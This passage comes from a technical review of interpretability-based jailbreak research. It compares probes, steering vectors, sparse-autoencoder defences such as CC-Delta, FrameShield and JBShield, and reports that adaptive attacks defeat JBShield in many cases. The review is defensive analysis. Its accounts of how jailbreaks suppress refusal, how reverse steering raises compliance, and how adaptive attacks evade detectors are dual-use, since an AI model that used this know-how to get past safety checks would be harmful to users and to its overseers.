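Because the MLP probes predicted no better than the linear ones, the case for non-linear features depends on steering. Kirch and colleagues changed the activations at every token in the middle layer and measured how often the models complied with 100 plain harmful requests. With the linear probe, they subtracted a fixed multiple of its weight vector w. With the other two, they used gradient descent, changing each activation in small steps until the probe's output p approached a target value t that meant "this jailbreak will fail":

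h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h, with L = (p − t)²

An MLP probe with eight hidden units computes p = c + Σₖ aₖ max(0, uₖ·h + bₖ) from an activation h. Unit k is active only when uₖ·h + bₖ is positive, so the gradient of p with respect to h is the sum of aₖuₖ over the active units. This gradient is an ordinary direction at any given activation. The probe is non-linear because the direction can change when different units are active.

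The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered.

| Model | No steering | Linear | Transformer | Fine-tuning | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 13% | 15% | 22% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 2% |
| Ministral 8B | 45% | 25% | 16% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 14% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Mean | 21.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% | 4.8% |

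Steering with the MLP probe had by far the largest average effect, and beat a single round of fine-tuning on the same data. It almost eliminated compliance on Gemma, Llama 3.2 and Ministral, but on Llama 3.1 and Qwen it reduced compliance by only two requests in a hundred, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Steering in the opposite direction made the models more compliant, again most strongly with the MLP probe.

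The comparison also changes both the type of probe and how far each activation moves. Gradient descent moves each activation by a different amount, depending on how far the probe's output p is from the target t, while the linear method moves them all equally. Some of the MLP probe's advantage may therefore come from adjusting the strength for each activation. The researchers could have tested this by using gradient descent with the linear probe too. Its gradient is 2(p − t)w, so every activation would still move along w, but only as far as necessary. The transformer probe also used gradient descent and did only slightly better than the linear one, so adjusting the strength is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

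The result also depends on how the researchers trained the probes. The MLP probe's advantage held when they steered in early or late layers, where mean compliance was 4.6% and 5.4%. But the order reversed when they trained the probes on the middle layer alone, with 13.2% for linear steering and 16.2% for MLP steering. It is hard to see why a non-linear feature would matter only in an average over all layers.

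Low compliance with harmful requests could also mean that the model refuses too many harmless ones. In the workshop version, MLP steering on Gemma reduced harmful compliance to 6%, and the model answered harmless requests at 10.2 times the rate of harmful ones, so it answered only about 60% of the harmless requests. The same calculation gives at least 70% for the model without steering.

### Why probe weights can steer badly

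If steering along a linear probe's weights has little effect, the feature may still be linear, because several studies suggest that those weights often aren't the best direction to steer along. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared probes for true and false statements and found that the difference between the two groups' mean activations classified statements about as well as logistic regression but had more effect on the model's output.

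Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can predict well with a direction that the model doesn't use. They analyse ridge regression, which fits a linear probe while penalising large weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the penalty. Suppose one component has a covariance of 1 with the label and a variance of 4. Another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.001 by chance. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 10, so the probe's direction is almost entirely noise. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.2 and about 0.001.

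As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone. For a yes-or-no label, these covariances are proportional to the mean difference, so the mean difference amounts to a probe with a very strong penalty. In Llama 2 7B, Emneby and colleagues took the activation for one person's name and replaced its component along a probe's direction with the value for another person. They then checked whether the model's predicted birth decade changed to match the second person's. With an unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. The best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction optimised for this test reduced it to 6.4. An intermediate penalty worked best, so the mean difference isn't necessarily ideal either.

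Their theory covers ordinary regression. Kirch and colleagues used logistic regression, but the same risk seems likely. Judging by the test set sizes, the probes for every model except Ministral had about 800 to 2,000 training examples, while the activations have 3,072 to 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, many different weight vectors can fit the training data equally well.

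Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much a model's output scores vary when an activation moves a fixed distance along a direction. Over 50 concepts in four models, mean differences had a 26% larger effect than probe weights, which had a 38% larger effect than random directions. Restricting the probes to directions that the output is sensitive to improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

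The pattern isn't universal. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built both kinds of direction in Llama 3.1 8B. To measure steering, they asked the model whether a behaviour was present in a transcript and scored the change in its answer, with 1 equal to the gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. On unfamiliar conversations about high-stakes situations, the logistic probe detected better than the mean difference (AUC 0.77 against 0.74). But at the highest strength, steering with the mean difference scored 1.34, and steering with the probe's weights scored only 0.32. Results for deception were similar. For sycophancy, a mean difference detected best, but the best steering came from the weights of a probe that had learned which tokens to attend to. The sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their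 last word, so averaging over all the tokens probably diluted the mean difference used for steering. On the unfamiliar high-stakes and deception data, steering also changed how the model classified transcripts much more than it changed what the model wrote.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examined how a model chooses between conflicting instructions, has a clearer exception. Steering with the average of four probes' weights raised the score for the intended behaviour from 0.13 to 0.53, while the direction that separated the examples best raised it to 0.16. That direction was a version of the mean difference that is normally corrected for covariance, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the plain mean difference. It does support the general point that a direction that separates examples well won't necessarily steer the model well.

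None of these studies steered with directions for jailbreak success. Kirch and colleagues could test this with their existing data by steering with the mean difference in activations between successful and failed attempts. If that worked much better than steering with the probe's weights, their linear results would reflect the use of logistic regression more than how jailbreaks work.

### How weak prediction and strong transfer can both be true

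Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed requires more precise information than preventing it from succeeding. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal is above 1.5, and a technique lowers the signal by 1. A request that starts at 2.3 drops to 1.3 and gets an answer, while one that starts at 2.7 drops to 1.7 and gets a refusal. Subtracting another technique's vector might raise the signal by 1 for both, so the model refuses both. To steer the model this way, Ball and colleagues needed only a large enough push in roughly the right direction. To predict which request would have succeeded, a probe has to distinguish 1.3 from 1.7 while the unfamiliar technique changes many other coordinates.

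Their experiments differ in other ways. Ball and colleagues got their clearest results on models that are easy to jailbreak, and steered models on jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, whereas Kirch and colleagues used mostly resistant models and steered them on plain requests. Kirch and colleagues also rejected any setting that noticeably lowered accuracy on MMLU, while Ball and colleagues accepted losses of up to 16 points. Stronger steering might have made Kirch and colleagues' linear method look better, but with a loss of accuracy they had ruled out.

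Plots of the activations don't settle the disagreement. In the workshop version, Kirch and colleagues plotted the activation differences for nine techniques and found that each formed its own cluster. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, projected activations from seven families of attack onto the three main axes of variation in Llama 3.1 8B. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. Dang and colleagues point out that such plots can't establish whether a shared safety direction exists. The main axes show where prompts differ most, and wrappers differ greatly in length, format and topic. A smaller component shared by all the techniques could be at right angles to all three axes, so it wouldn't appear in the plot.

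Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found a clear separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts in several model families, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They treated all jailbreaks as one group, so their result doesn't show that different techniques move the activations in the same way. The separation may also depend on the type of input. *SALLIE* (2026) found that image attacks formed fairly distinct regions, while text attacks overlapped more with ordinary text.

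### Prediction from one model to another

A related question is whether a jailbreak's success on one model predicts its success on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 techniques on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models, collecting 10 answers to each prompt. They defined a jailbreak's strength on one model as the average harmfulness score of that model's answers. They counted the jailbreak as a success on another model if the most harmful answer from that model scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

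To compare how two models represent text, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. The similarity is

(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model)

This measure can compare models whose activations have different numbers of coordinates, and it doesn't use refusals. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues also found that making two models more similar increased transfer between them, so the relationship probably doesn't just reflect which models they chose.

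Similar models often come from the same developer and share training data, which could account for part of the correlation. But even closely related models can differ considerably. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 4.7% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7% worked at most one time in ten on every model. A prompt that was reliable on one model carried over more often to models built from the same base model than to others. For most prompts, then, a probe that predicts success has to capture something about the particular model as well as the technique, so Kirch and colleagues' decision to train separate probes for each model was sensible.

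## Sparse features and separated components in place of one dense direction

A jailbreak vector contains wrapper content as well as the change that makes the model comply, so subtracting it moves the activations along both. Several groups have therefore tried to split such vectors and keep only the parts that matter for safety.

### Several features in one direction

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, split the change that safety training makes to a model's activations into separate components. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the original model's activations to the fine-tuned model's and used the singular vectors of the change as components. In later layers, the largest component predicted refusals about as well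 as a probe did. Some smaller components responded to particular kinds of wording. In one handwritten jailbreak, the second component at layer 14 responded mainly to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the sixth to "happy" and "help" in a forced opening.

In early layers, the probe predicted refusals better than the largest component. But the best of the first 100 components was almost as accurate as the probe, even though all 100 were nearly at right angles to the probe's direction. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe's direction combines several safety features. Choosing the best of 100 components inflates its accuracy, but a similar search among components taken directly from the activations did not find good predictors.

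A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many more parts. It is a network, trained without labels, that encodes an activation h as a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and then decodes the list into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so the decoder rebuilds the activation from a few directions out of many thousands. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept.

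### How CC-Delta selects features

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use publicly available sparse autoencoders to build a defence called CC-Delta, short for context-conditioned delta steering. It has six steps:

1. Pair each harmful request with a jailbreak prompt that contains the request word for word, and find the request's tokens in both.
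2. Encode the activations at these tokens with the sparse autoencoder, average each feature over the tokens, and subtract the jailbroken average from the plain one.
3. Drop features whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of the pairs, since they probably reflect a style that the wrappers share.
4. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each remaining feature shifts consistently up or down.
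5. Rank the features that pass by |median difference| / (standard deviation + a small constant).
6. While the model runs, add α times the mean difference to the top n features at each token, then decode the result.

Comparing activations at the same tokens prevents differences between the prompts' last tokens from affecting the result. Each activation depends only on earlier text, so the comparison detects only the effect of the wrapper text before the request.

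The Wilcoxon test ranks the non-zero differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones, so a few extreme pairs can't determine the result. The autoencoders have about 65,000 to 131,000 features, and an uncorrected 5% threshold could select thousands of them by chance. The researchers therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the selected features at about 5%.

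The ranking places features that change consistently above those that change by larger but less consistent amounts. If a feature's differences over five pairs are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, the median is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so the score, which is the median divided by the standard deviation, is 1.8. A feature with differences of 9, −8, 7, −9 and 8 has a larger median, 7, but a standard deviation of about 8.1, so it scores only 0.9. The median covers all pairs, so a feature that changes in fewer than half of them scores zero. In practice, the method favours features that change in roughly 50–95% of the pairs.

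### Safety and utility compared with dense steering

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four open chat models with 808 harmful requests, half for training and half for testing. To every request they applied twelve fixed techniques, of which six are wrappers and six rewrite the request by splitting its words or adding persuasion. They built the defence from five of the wrappers and held out all the rewriting techniques and the sixth wrapper, which uses fake JSON examples. They also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt in response to the target's answers.

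Safety here is 100 minus the average harmfulness score on a 0–100 scale. Utility is the average of three measures: MMLU, the fluency of the answers, and IFEval, a test of how well the model follows instructions. The main comparison is with dense steering, which adds the mean difference between plain and jailbroken activations, averaged over all the prompt's tokens. For each method, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered none of the three utility measures by more than a given number of points. The table gives results over all twelve fixed techniques with this limit set to 10 points.

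| Model | Safety, no defence | Safety, CC-Delta | Safety, dense steering | IFEval change, CC-Delta | IFEval change, dense steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | −9.4 | −9.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | −9.1 | −7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | −6.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | −7.4 | −8.8 |

CC-Delta has a clear advantage on Llama and Qwen, a small one on Gemma 2B and almost none on Gemma 9B. On Qwen, another dense method, which fits a separate linear map to each coordinate, reached 68.8 and lost 3.2 points of utility, compared with 5.3 for CC-Delta.

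On the seven held-out techniques, CC-Delta balanced safety and utility better than either dense method on all four models, and the gap was widest on Llama. On Gemma 9B, dense steering did better than CC-Delta on the training wrappers but worse on the held-out techniques. We would expect this if the dense vector contained more content specific to those wrappers.

The results for PAIR point the same way. This table gives safety scores for two limits on the loss of utility.

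| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10 points | Dense, 10 points | CC-Delta, 25 points | Dense, 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 27.5 |

CC-Delta transfers better, but with the tighter limit it still lets through most of the harmful answers PAIR elicits. PAIR is also a limited test of an adaptive attack, because it reacts to the model's answers but doesn't use the autoencoder or the selected features.

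Filtering prompts with OpenAI's moderation service raised safety on the twelve fixed techniques to 79–84, higher than CC-Delta's result on every model in the first table. This comparison assumes that the filter does not reduce utility, which ignores any harmless prompts it blocks. Against PAIR, the filter reached 36–39, and CC-Delta beat it on three of the four models, but only with the 25-point limit.

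CC-Delta mainly harms instruction-following. With the 10-point limit, IFEval fell by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU fell by less than 3. Across settings, IFEval fell roughly linearly as safety rose. Many of the techniques work by giving the model instructions, such as playing a character or using a particular format, so features that make it less responsive to a jailbreak may also make it less responsive to ordinary instructions. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. The drop in IFEval also suggests that part of the mixture can't be separated, because the model may use the same features to follow a jailbreak and to follow ordinary instructions.

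### Why the intervention equals one dense vector

Sparse steering looks quite different from adding a vector to the activations, but Assogba and colleagues show that for fixed settings the two are the same. Let s be the change to the features: α times the mean difference for the selected features and zero for the rest. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations perfectly, so CC-Delta adds back the reconstruction error, h − decode(z). The steered activation is therefore

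h′ = decode(z + s) + h − decode(z)

The decoder multiplies by W_dec and adds a constant, so decode(z + s) = decode(z) + W_dec s. The decode(z) terms cancel, leaving

h′ = h + W_dec s

The added vector W_dec s doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can be computed once and then added without running the autoencoder. In the researchers' measurements, the two versions differed by about one or two parts in ten million, and running the autoencoder at every token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the precomputed vector.

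CC-Delta is therefore ordinary linear steering with a better-chosen direction. If it kept every feature, W_dec s would be α times the mean difference between the autoencoder's reconstructions of the plain and jailbroken activations, which is close to the dense vector for those tokens. Selecting features removes most of the terms from the sum W_dec s. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 3), where (1, 0) comes from a feature that affects refusal and (0, 3) comes from wrapper content. Dense steering that raises the first coordinate by 2 also raises the second by 6, while steering with only the refusal feature leaves the second unchanged.

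These results suggest that the plain mean difference is often a poor choice of vector. They aren't evidence against linear steering, or for the non-linear probe interventions of Kirch and colleagues. Some of CC-Delta's advantage may also come from its extra setting, the number of features, which gave the researchers more combinations to choose from.

Tests on Llama suggest that the selection steps matter. Averaging over all tokens instead of the matched ones worsened the balance of safety and utility, as did ranking features only by the size of the shift. With both changes, safety was high but utility collapsed. A dense vector built from only the matched tokens, without selecting features, did not improve safety. Effective steering usually needed tens to hundreds of features, which may explain why earlier attempts with a handful of features failed.

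It is less clear what the selected features represent. All of the top 25 on Llama were weaker in jailbroken prompts than in plain ones, and only six were active in the jailbroken prompts at all. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates, which would fit Ball and colleagues' finding of a weaker harmfulness signal. But only the top feature, which responds to text about legal limits on free speech, seems relevant. Automatic descriptions of the others mention musicians, drinks and Java classes.

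Some of these features may respond to position instead of harm. A plain request comes at the start of the prompt, while a wrapped one can come hundreds of tokens later. Researchers could check this by putting harmless text of the same length before each plain request and seeing which differences remain.

A sparse autoencoder can also work as a defence without anyone choosing features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that passing the residual stream through a sparse autoencoder reduced jailbreak success by up to a factor of five, including for suffixes optimised with access to the model's internals. Unlike CC-Delta, this method changes each activation by a different amount, so one fixed vector can't replace it.

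### Separating a request's goal from its framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, train a network to separate two chosen concepts, a prompt's goal (what the user wants) and its framing (how the prompt presents that goal). Many jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only the framing, for example by presenting the request as research for a film script. These prompts are fluent and follow no fixed template, so a detector can't rely on odd text.

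The researchers first built a collection called GoalFrameBench by having GPT-4.1 rewrite jailbreaks and harmless prompts to change either the goal or the framing while keeping the other. Including the bare goals, the collection has 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing. In one pair, the shared goal is to learn how to protect creative work from piracy, framed once as research for a film script and once as a forum post for a documentary drama.

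They then trained a module called ReDAct on activations from an existing language model, whose weights they left unchanged. One small network turns the activation into a goal vector, v_g, and another turns it into a framing vector, v_f. The main training objective has three parts:

- A contrastive loss moves the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal closer together and those of prompts with different goals further apart. It does the same for framing.
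- An orthogonality loss penalises the average of (v_g·v_f)², so that the two vectors overlap less.
- A reconstruction loss requires a third network to recover the original activation from the two vectors, which discourages them from losing information.

The researchers allow some overlap, since not every goal makes sense in every framing. They also prove that, with unlimited data and under idealised training conditions, each vector would fully identify its own concept. Neither the proof nor the orthogonality loss guarantees that a vector contains nothing about the other concept. If g is a number describing the goal, then v_g = (g, 0) and v_f = (0, g) are at right angles, but the goal can be read from either. The researchers therefore added a training signal that penalises information about one concept in the other's vector.

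The separation is partial. On Llama 3 8B, goals explained 37% of the variance in the goal vectors, and framings explained 18%. In the framing vectors, framings explained 22% and goals explained 18%, so these vectors contain almost as much information about the goal as about the framing. For Mistral 7B, the main text and the appendix give different values, and those in the appendix (23–26% for all four combinations) show almost no separation.

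FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, looks for unusual framings. It computes the mean and covariance of the framing vectors for about 1,200 harmless prompts. It then finds the main directions in which these vectors vary, sets aside the ones that account for 80% of the variance, and scores a new prompt along the rest:

score = Σ (uᵢ·(v_f − mean))² / λᵢ

where uᵢ is one of the remaining directions and λᵢ is the variance of the harmless prompts along it. A prompt gets a high score if its framing vector moves a long way in directions where harmless framings hardly vary. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless prompts should exceed it. The boundary is therefore curved, and no direction for jailbreaks is needed.

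One version of FrameShield uses the model's last layer, and the other uses the layer that best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones. The table compares their accuracy on GoalFrameBench with that of JBShield, the detector from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% |
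| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 89% |

The FrameShield version with a chosen layer beats JBShield on every model, though by only one point on Llama 3. The comparison favours FrameShield, because ReDAct learned from the same collection of prompts. Results on the original jailbreak prompts are harder to interpret. On Mistral, FrameShield had higher accuracy than JBShield (92% against 88%) but a much lower F1 score (64% against 88%), which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If F1 was defined in the usual way, jailbreaks must have made up at most about 16% of the prompts in FrameShield's test and at least 40% in JBShield's, so the two accuracies aren't comparable.

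We also can't be sure that FrameShield detects framing. The researchers made some of the harmless prompts by putting a harmless goal into a jailbreak's framing. A vector that contained only framing couldn't separate these from real jailbreaks, so information about the goal that remains in the vector probably helps. When the researchers left some categories of goal out of the harmless reference set and tested on those categories, the version with a chosen layer became less accurate on five of the eight models. On Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy fell from 94% to 65%. They did not test on held-out kinds of framing, which would be the closest test of how it handles a new jailbreak technique.

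Farzam and colleagues also trained ReDAct separately at different layers. In the second half of the network, the goal signal and the framing signal were strongest at different layers, and the exact layers varied by model. Training converged faster near the output, which suggests that the two signals are easier to separate there. They suggest that models process goals and framings through distinct pathways. But training converged poorly at some layers of Mistral and Llama 3, so a weak signal at a layer may reflect poor training more than what the model represents there.

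### Refusal as a region with several dimensions

Refusal can also be divided into parts. Wollschläger and colleagues describe it with cones, which contain every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles and no λ is negative. With two vectors, this is the wedge between them. In all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions influence refusal. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone had only a weak effect, especially in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since activations have 1,536 coordinates in the smallest Qwen model and 5,120 in the largest.

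Since directions at right angles can still interact, Wollschläger and colleagues count two directions as independent only if removing either one from the activations leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. The independent directions they found later in the search were weaker. They optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

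They also found that adding a single optimised direction to the activations, instead of the mean difference, made the model refuse more harmful prompts at any given rate of refusing harmless ones. As with CC-Delta, a better choice of vector improved linear steering.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* concludes that one direction is enough for refusals that come from safety training. This and the existence of a five-dimensional cone can both be true, because if every direction in the cone can control refusal, any one of them is enough. The study compared sets of one, two, three and five directions on two models and found that adding directions brought little improvement. Three ways of extracting the directions also gave different vectors that worked about equally well. Five directions were not enough for refusals that follow from an instruction, such as when a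 system prompt tells the model to decline everything and the user asks about nuclear fusion.

Refusal directions also vary with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions for eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between them were typically 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Most of the directions shared a baseline of harmless prompts, which raises the cosines, as the shared plain requests do in Ball and colleagues' work.

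Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma made it refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as a single control for refusal, although the wording of the refusals differed. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma point out that it wasn't human. Because the steering was strong enough to make Gemma refuse nearly every prompt, differences between the directions would have been hard to see. On Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete questions had almost no effect on how often the model refused.

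Features found with sparse autoencoders may explain why different directions have such similar effects. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a larger set that appear in only one or a few kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers. Each direction could combine the shared features, which make the model refuse, with others that affect how it words the refusal.

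Matched prompts provide further evidence that refusals differ by type. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used 213 sets of four prompts to compare refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to safety. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than those for the matched control prompts were, so shared templates can't explain the similarity between refusals.

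In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) also found refusal spread over several dimensions in Qwen 3 models that reason before answering. It is still unclear how the sets of directions found by different methods relate. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions, which makes it harder to disable by removing a single direction.

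## Defences that detect and correct jailbreaks with these directions

A defender can detect jailbreaks by scoring a prompt on the position of its activations along a direction, and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The defender can also add or subtract the direction's vector to change how the model responds, which is called steering. FrameShield only raises alarms. CC-Delta has no detector and steers every prompt by the same amount. Most other designs steer only when a detector fires.

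### Why most defences wait for a detector

A vector strong enough to restore refusal on a jailbreak can also make the model refuse harmless questions. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroArmor*, measured how much a detector reduces these refusals on Llama 3 8B. Their full defence let through 1.6% of 2,416 jailbreak prompts and blocked 22% of a set of harmless requests, many of them on sensitive topics. When they removed the detector and corrected every prompt, no jailbreak succeeded, but the model blocked all of the harmless requests.

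A gentler correction has a smaller effect. The vision-language defence by Wei and colleagues removes part of an image's effect on the activations. Lowering its detection threshold to zero reduced attack success on LLaVA 1.5 7B from 12.4% to 11.4%, but also reduced accuracy on a set of science questions from 64.0% to 59.3%.

A detector's false alarms matter more in ordinary use, where jailbreaks are rare, than on a balanced test set. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it will catch 95 jailbreaks and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real. The correction therefore has to be mild enough that a harmless prompt flagged by mistake still gets a useful answer.

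### How JBShield detects and corrects a jailbreak

Zhang and colleagues calibrate JBShield with 30 harmless prompts, 30 plain harmful ones and 30 jailbreak prompts made with one technique. They use these prompts to extract a toxic vector v_t and a jailbreak vector v_j, the singular vectors described earlier. Each vector comes from the layer where the two groups of prompts compared to find it are least similar, so the jailbreak layer can differ between techniques.

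For a new prompt with last-token activation h, the detector computes two scores at the corresponding layers:

toxic score = cos(h − average harmless activation, v_t)

jailbreak score = cos(h − average harmful activation, v_j)

Each score has a threshold, chosen on the calibration prompts to maximise the percentage of true cases caught minus the percentage of other prompts wrongly flagged. For example, a threshold that catches 95% and wrongly flags 10% has a difference of 85 points, so it is better than one that catches 99% and wrongly flags 20%, which has a difference of 79.

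JBShield treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if its toxic score and its jailbreak score both reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should reach only the toxic threshold, and the defence leaves it to the model to refuse. Harmless role-play should reach only the jailbreak threshold. Requiring both reduces false alarms but misses more jailbreaks. If each score independently caught 95% of jailbreaks, requiring both would catch about 90%.

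When the detector fires, JBShield changes the activations at the same two layers:

at the toxic layer: h′ = h + δ_t v_t

at the jailbreak layer: h′ = h − δ_j v_j

Making the prompt look more toxic is meant to trigger the refusal that the model learned in safety training. The strengths δ_t and δ_j are the differences in average projection described earlier.

### JBShield's results and weak spots

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models against the nine techniques listed earlier. The detector's mean F1 score was 0.94. The correction reduced average attack success from 61% to 2%, or to 2.6% when averaging the individual results. They also tested each half of the correction alone. The table shows averages over the nine techniques.

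| Model | Detection F1 | Success, no defence | Success, full correction | Only subtracting the jailbreak vector | Only adding the toxic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 77% | 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.95 | 69% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.96 | 64% | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.91 | 44% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.96 | 49% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Either half of the correction alone removes most of the successes on every model except Mistral, where the two halves work much better together. Even there, though, optimised suffixes succeeded 36% of the time against the full correction and 20% against either half. With only 50 prompts per technique, some of these differences could be chance, and a technique that never succeeded in the test could still have a true success rate of up to 6%.

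Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 2%, as expected, since the correction applies only to prompts that the detector flags. Harmless role-play would be a harder test because in two of the five models the toxic score passed its threshold on most of the harmless AutoDAN prompts described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also report that JBShield detects jailbreaks far better than existing tools, but the comparison looks unfair. They say they used equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, so a detector that flags nothing would be 50% accurate, yet they list several existing tools at 0%. Those tools' F1 scores match what one would get by counting only the jailbreak prompts, so the results apparently leave out the harmless prompts that the tools correctly didn't flag.

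How well the detector works depends on the calibration prompts. With 10 examples of PAIR, its F1 score on Mistral was 0.18 and its accuracy was 55%, which on a balanced test set means it caught about one PAIR prompt in ten. With 30 examples, the F1 score rose to 0.86. More examples made detection worse for two other techniques. For splitting and reassembly, the F1 score fell from 0.85 with 10 examples to 0.77 with 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but more data normally reduces overfitting. Perhaps one vector fits a varied set of prompts less well than a small, similar one.

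They also calibrated the detector on one technique and tested it on another. On Mistral, accuracy was usually above 84%, which suggests that the techniques share something the detector can measure. The exception was Puzzler, which gives the model indirect clues about the request. Accuracy stayed near 75%, but F1 dropped below 0.2. A balanced test set can't produce both figures, so there were probably few Puzzler prompts and many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation.

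A more basic problem is that the jailbreak layer and vector depend on the technique, and a defender doesn't know which technique a real prompt uses. The defender could run nine versions of the detector in parallel, one per technique. Their false alarms would add up, but the total rate could not exceed the share of harmless prompts that pass the toxic threshold.

### The re-evaluation and its replacement

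Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks of their own, designed with knowledge of the defence, and the attacks rarely succeeded. Each attack's average success rate across the five models was at most 4%, although the paper reports 0.4% for one attack whose individual results average 3.6%. All three attacks failed completely on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, report that a stronger adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 46% of the time on average against the detector alone. With the correction switched on, it succeeded 24–31% of the time, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 0%. These percentages leave out requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Counting those as failures lowers the 46% to about 43%. Recalibrating JBShield with between 10 and 50 prompts didn't fix the problem, so an unlucky choice of calibration prompts can't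 explain it.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses only the refusal direction and looks for prompts with unusual activations. It has four steps:

1. Extract a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
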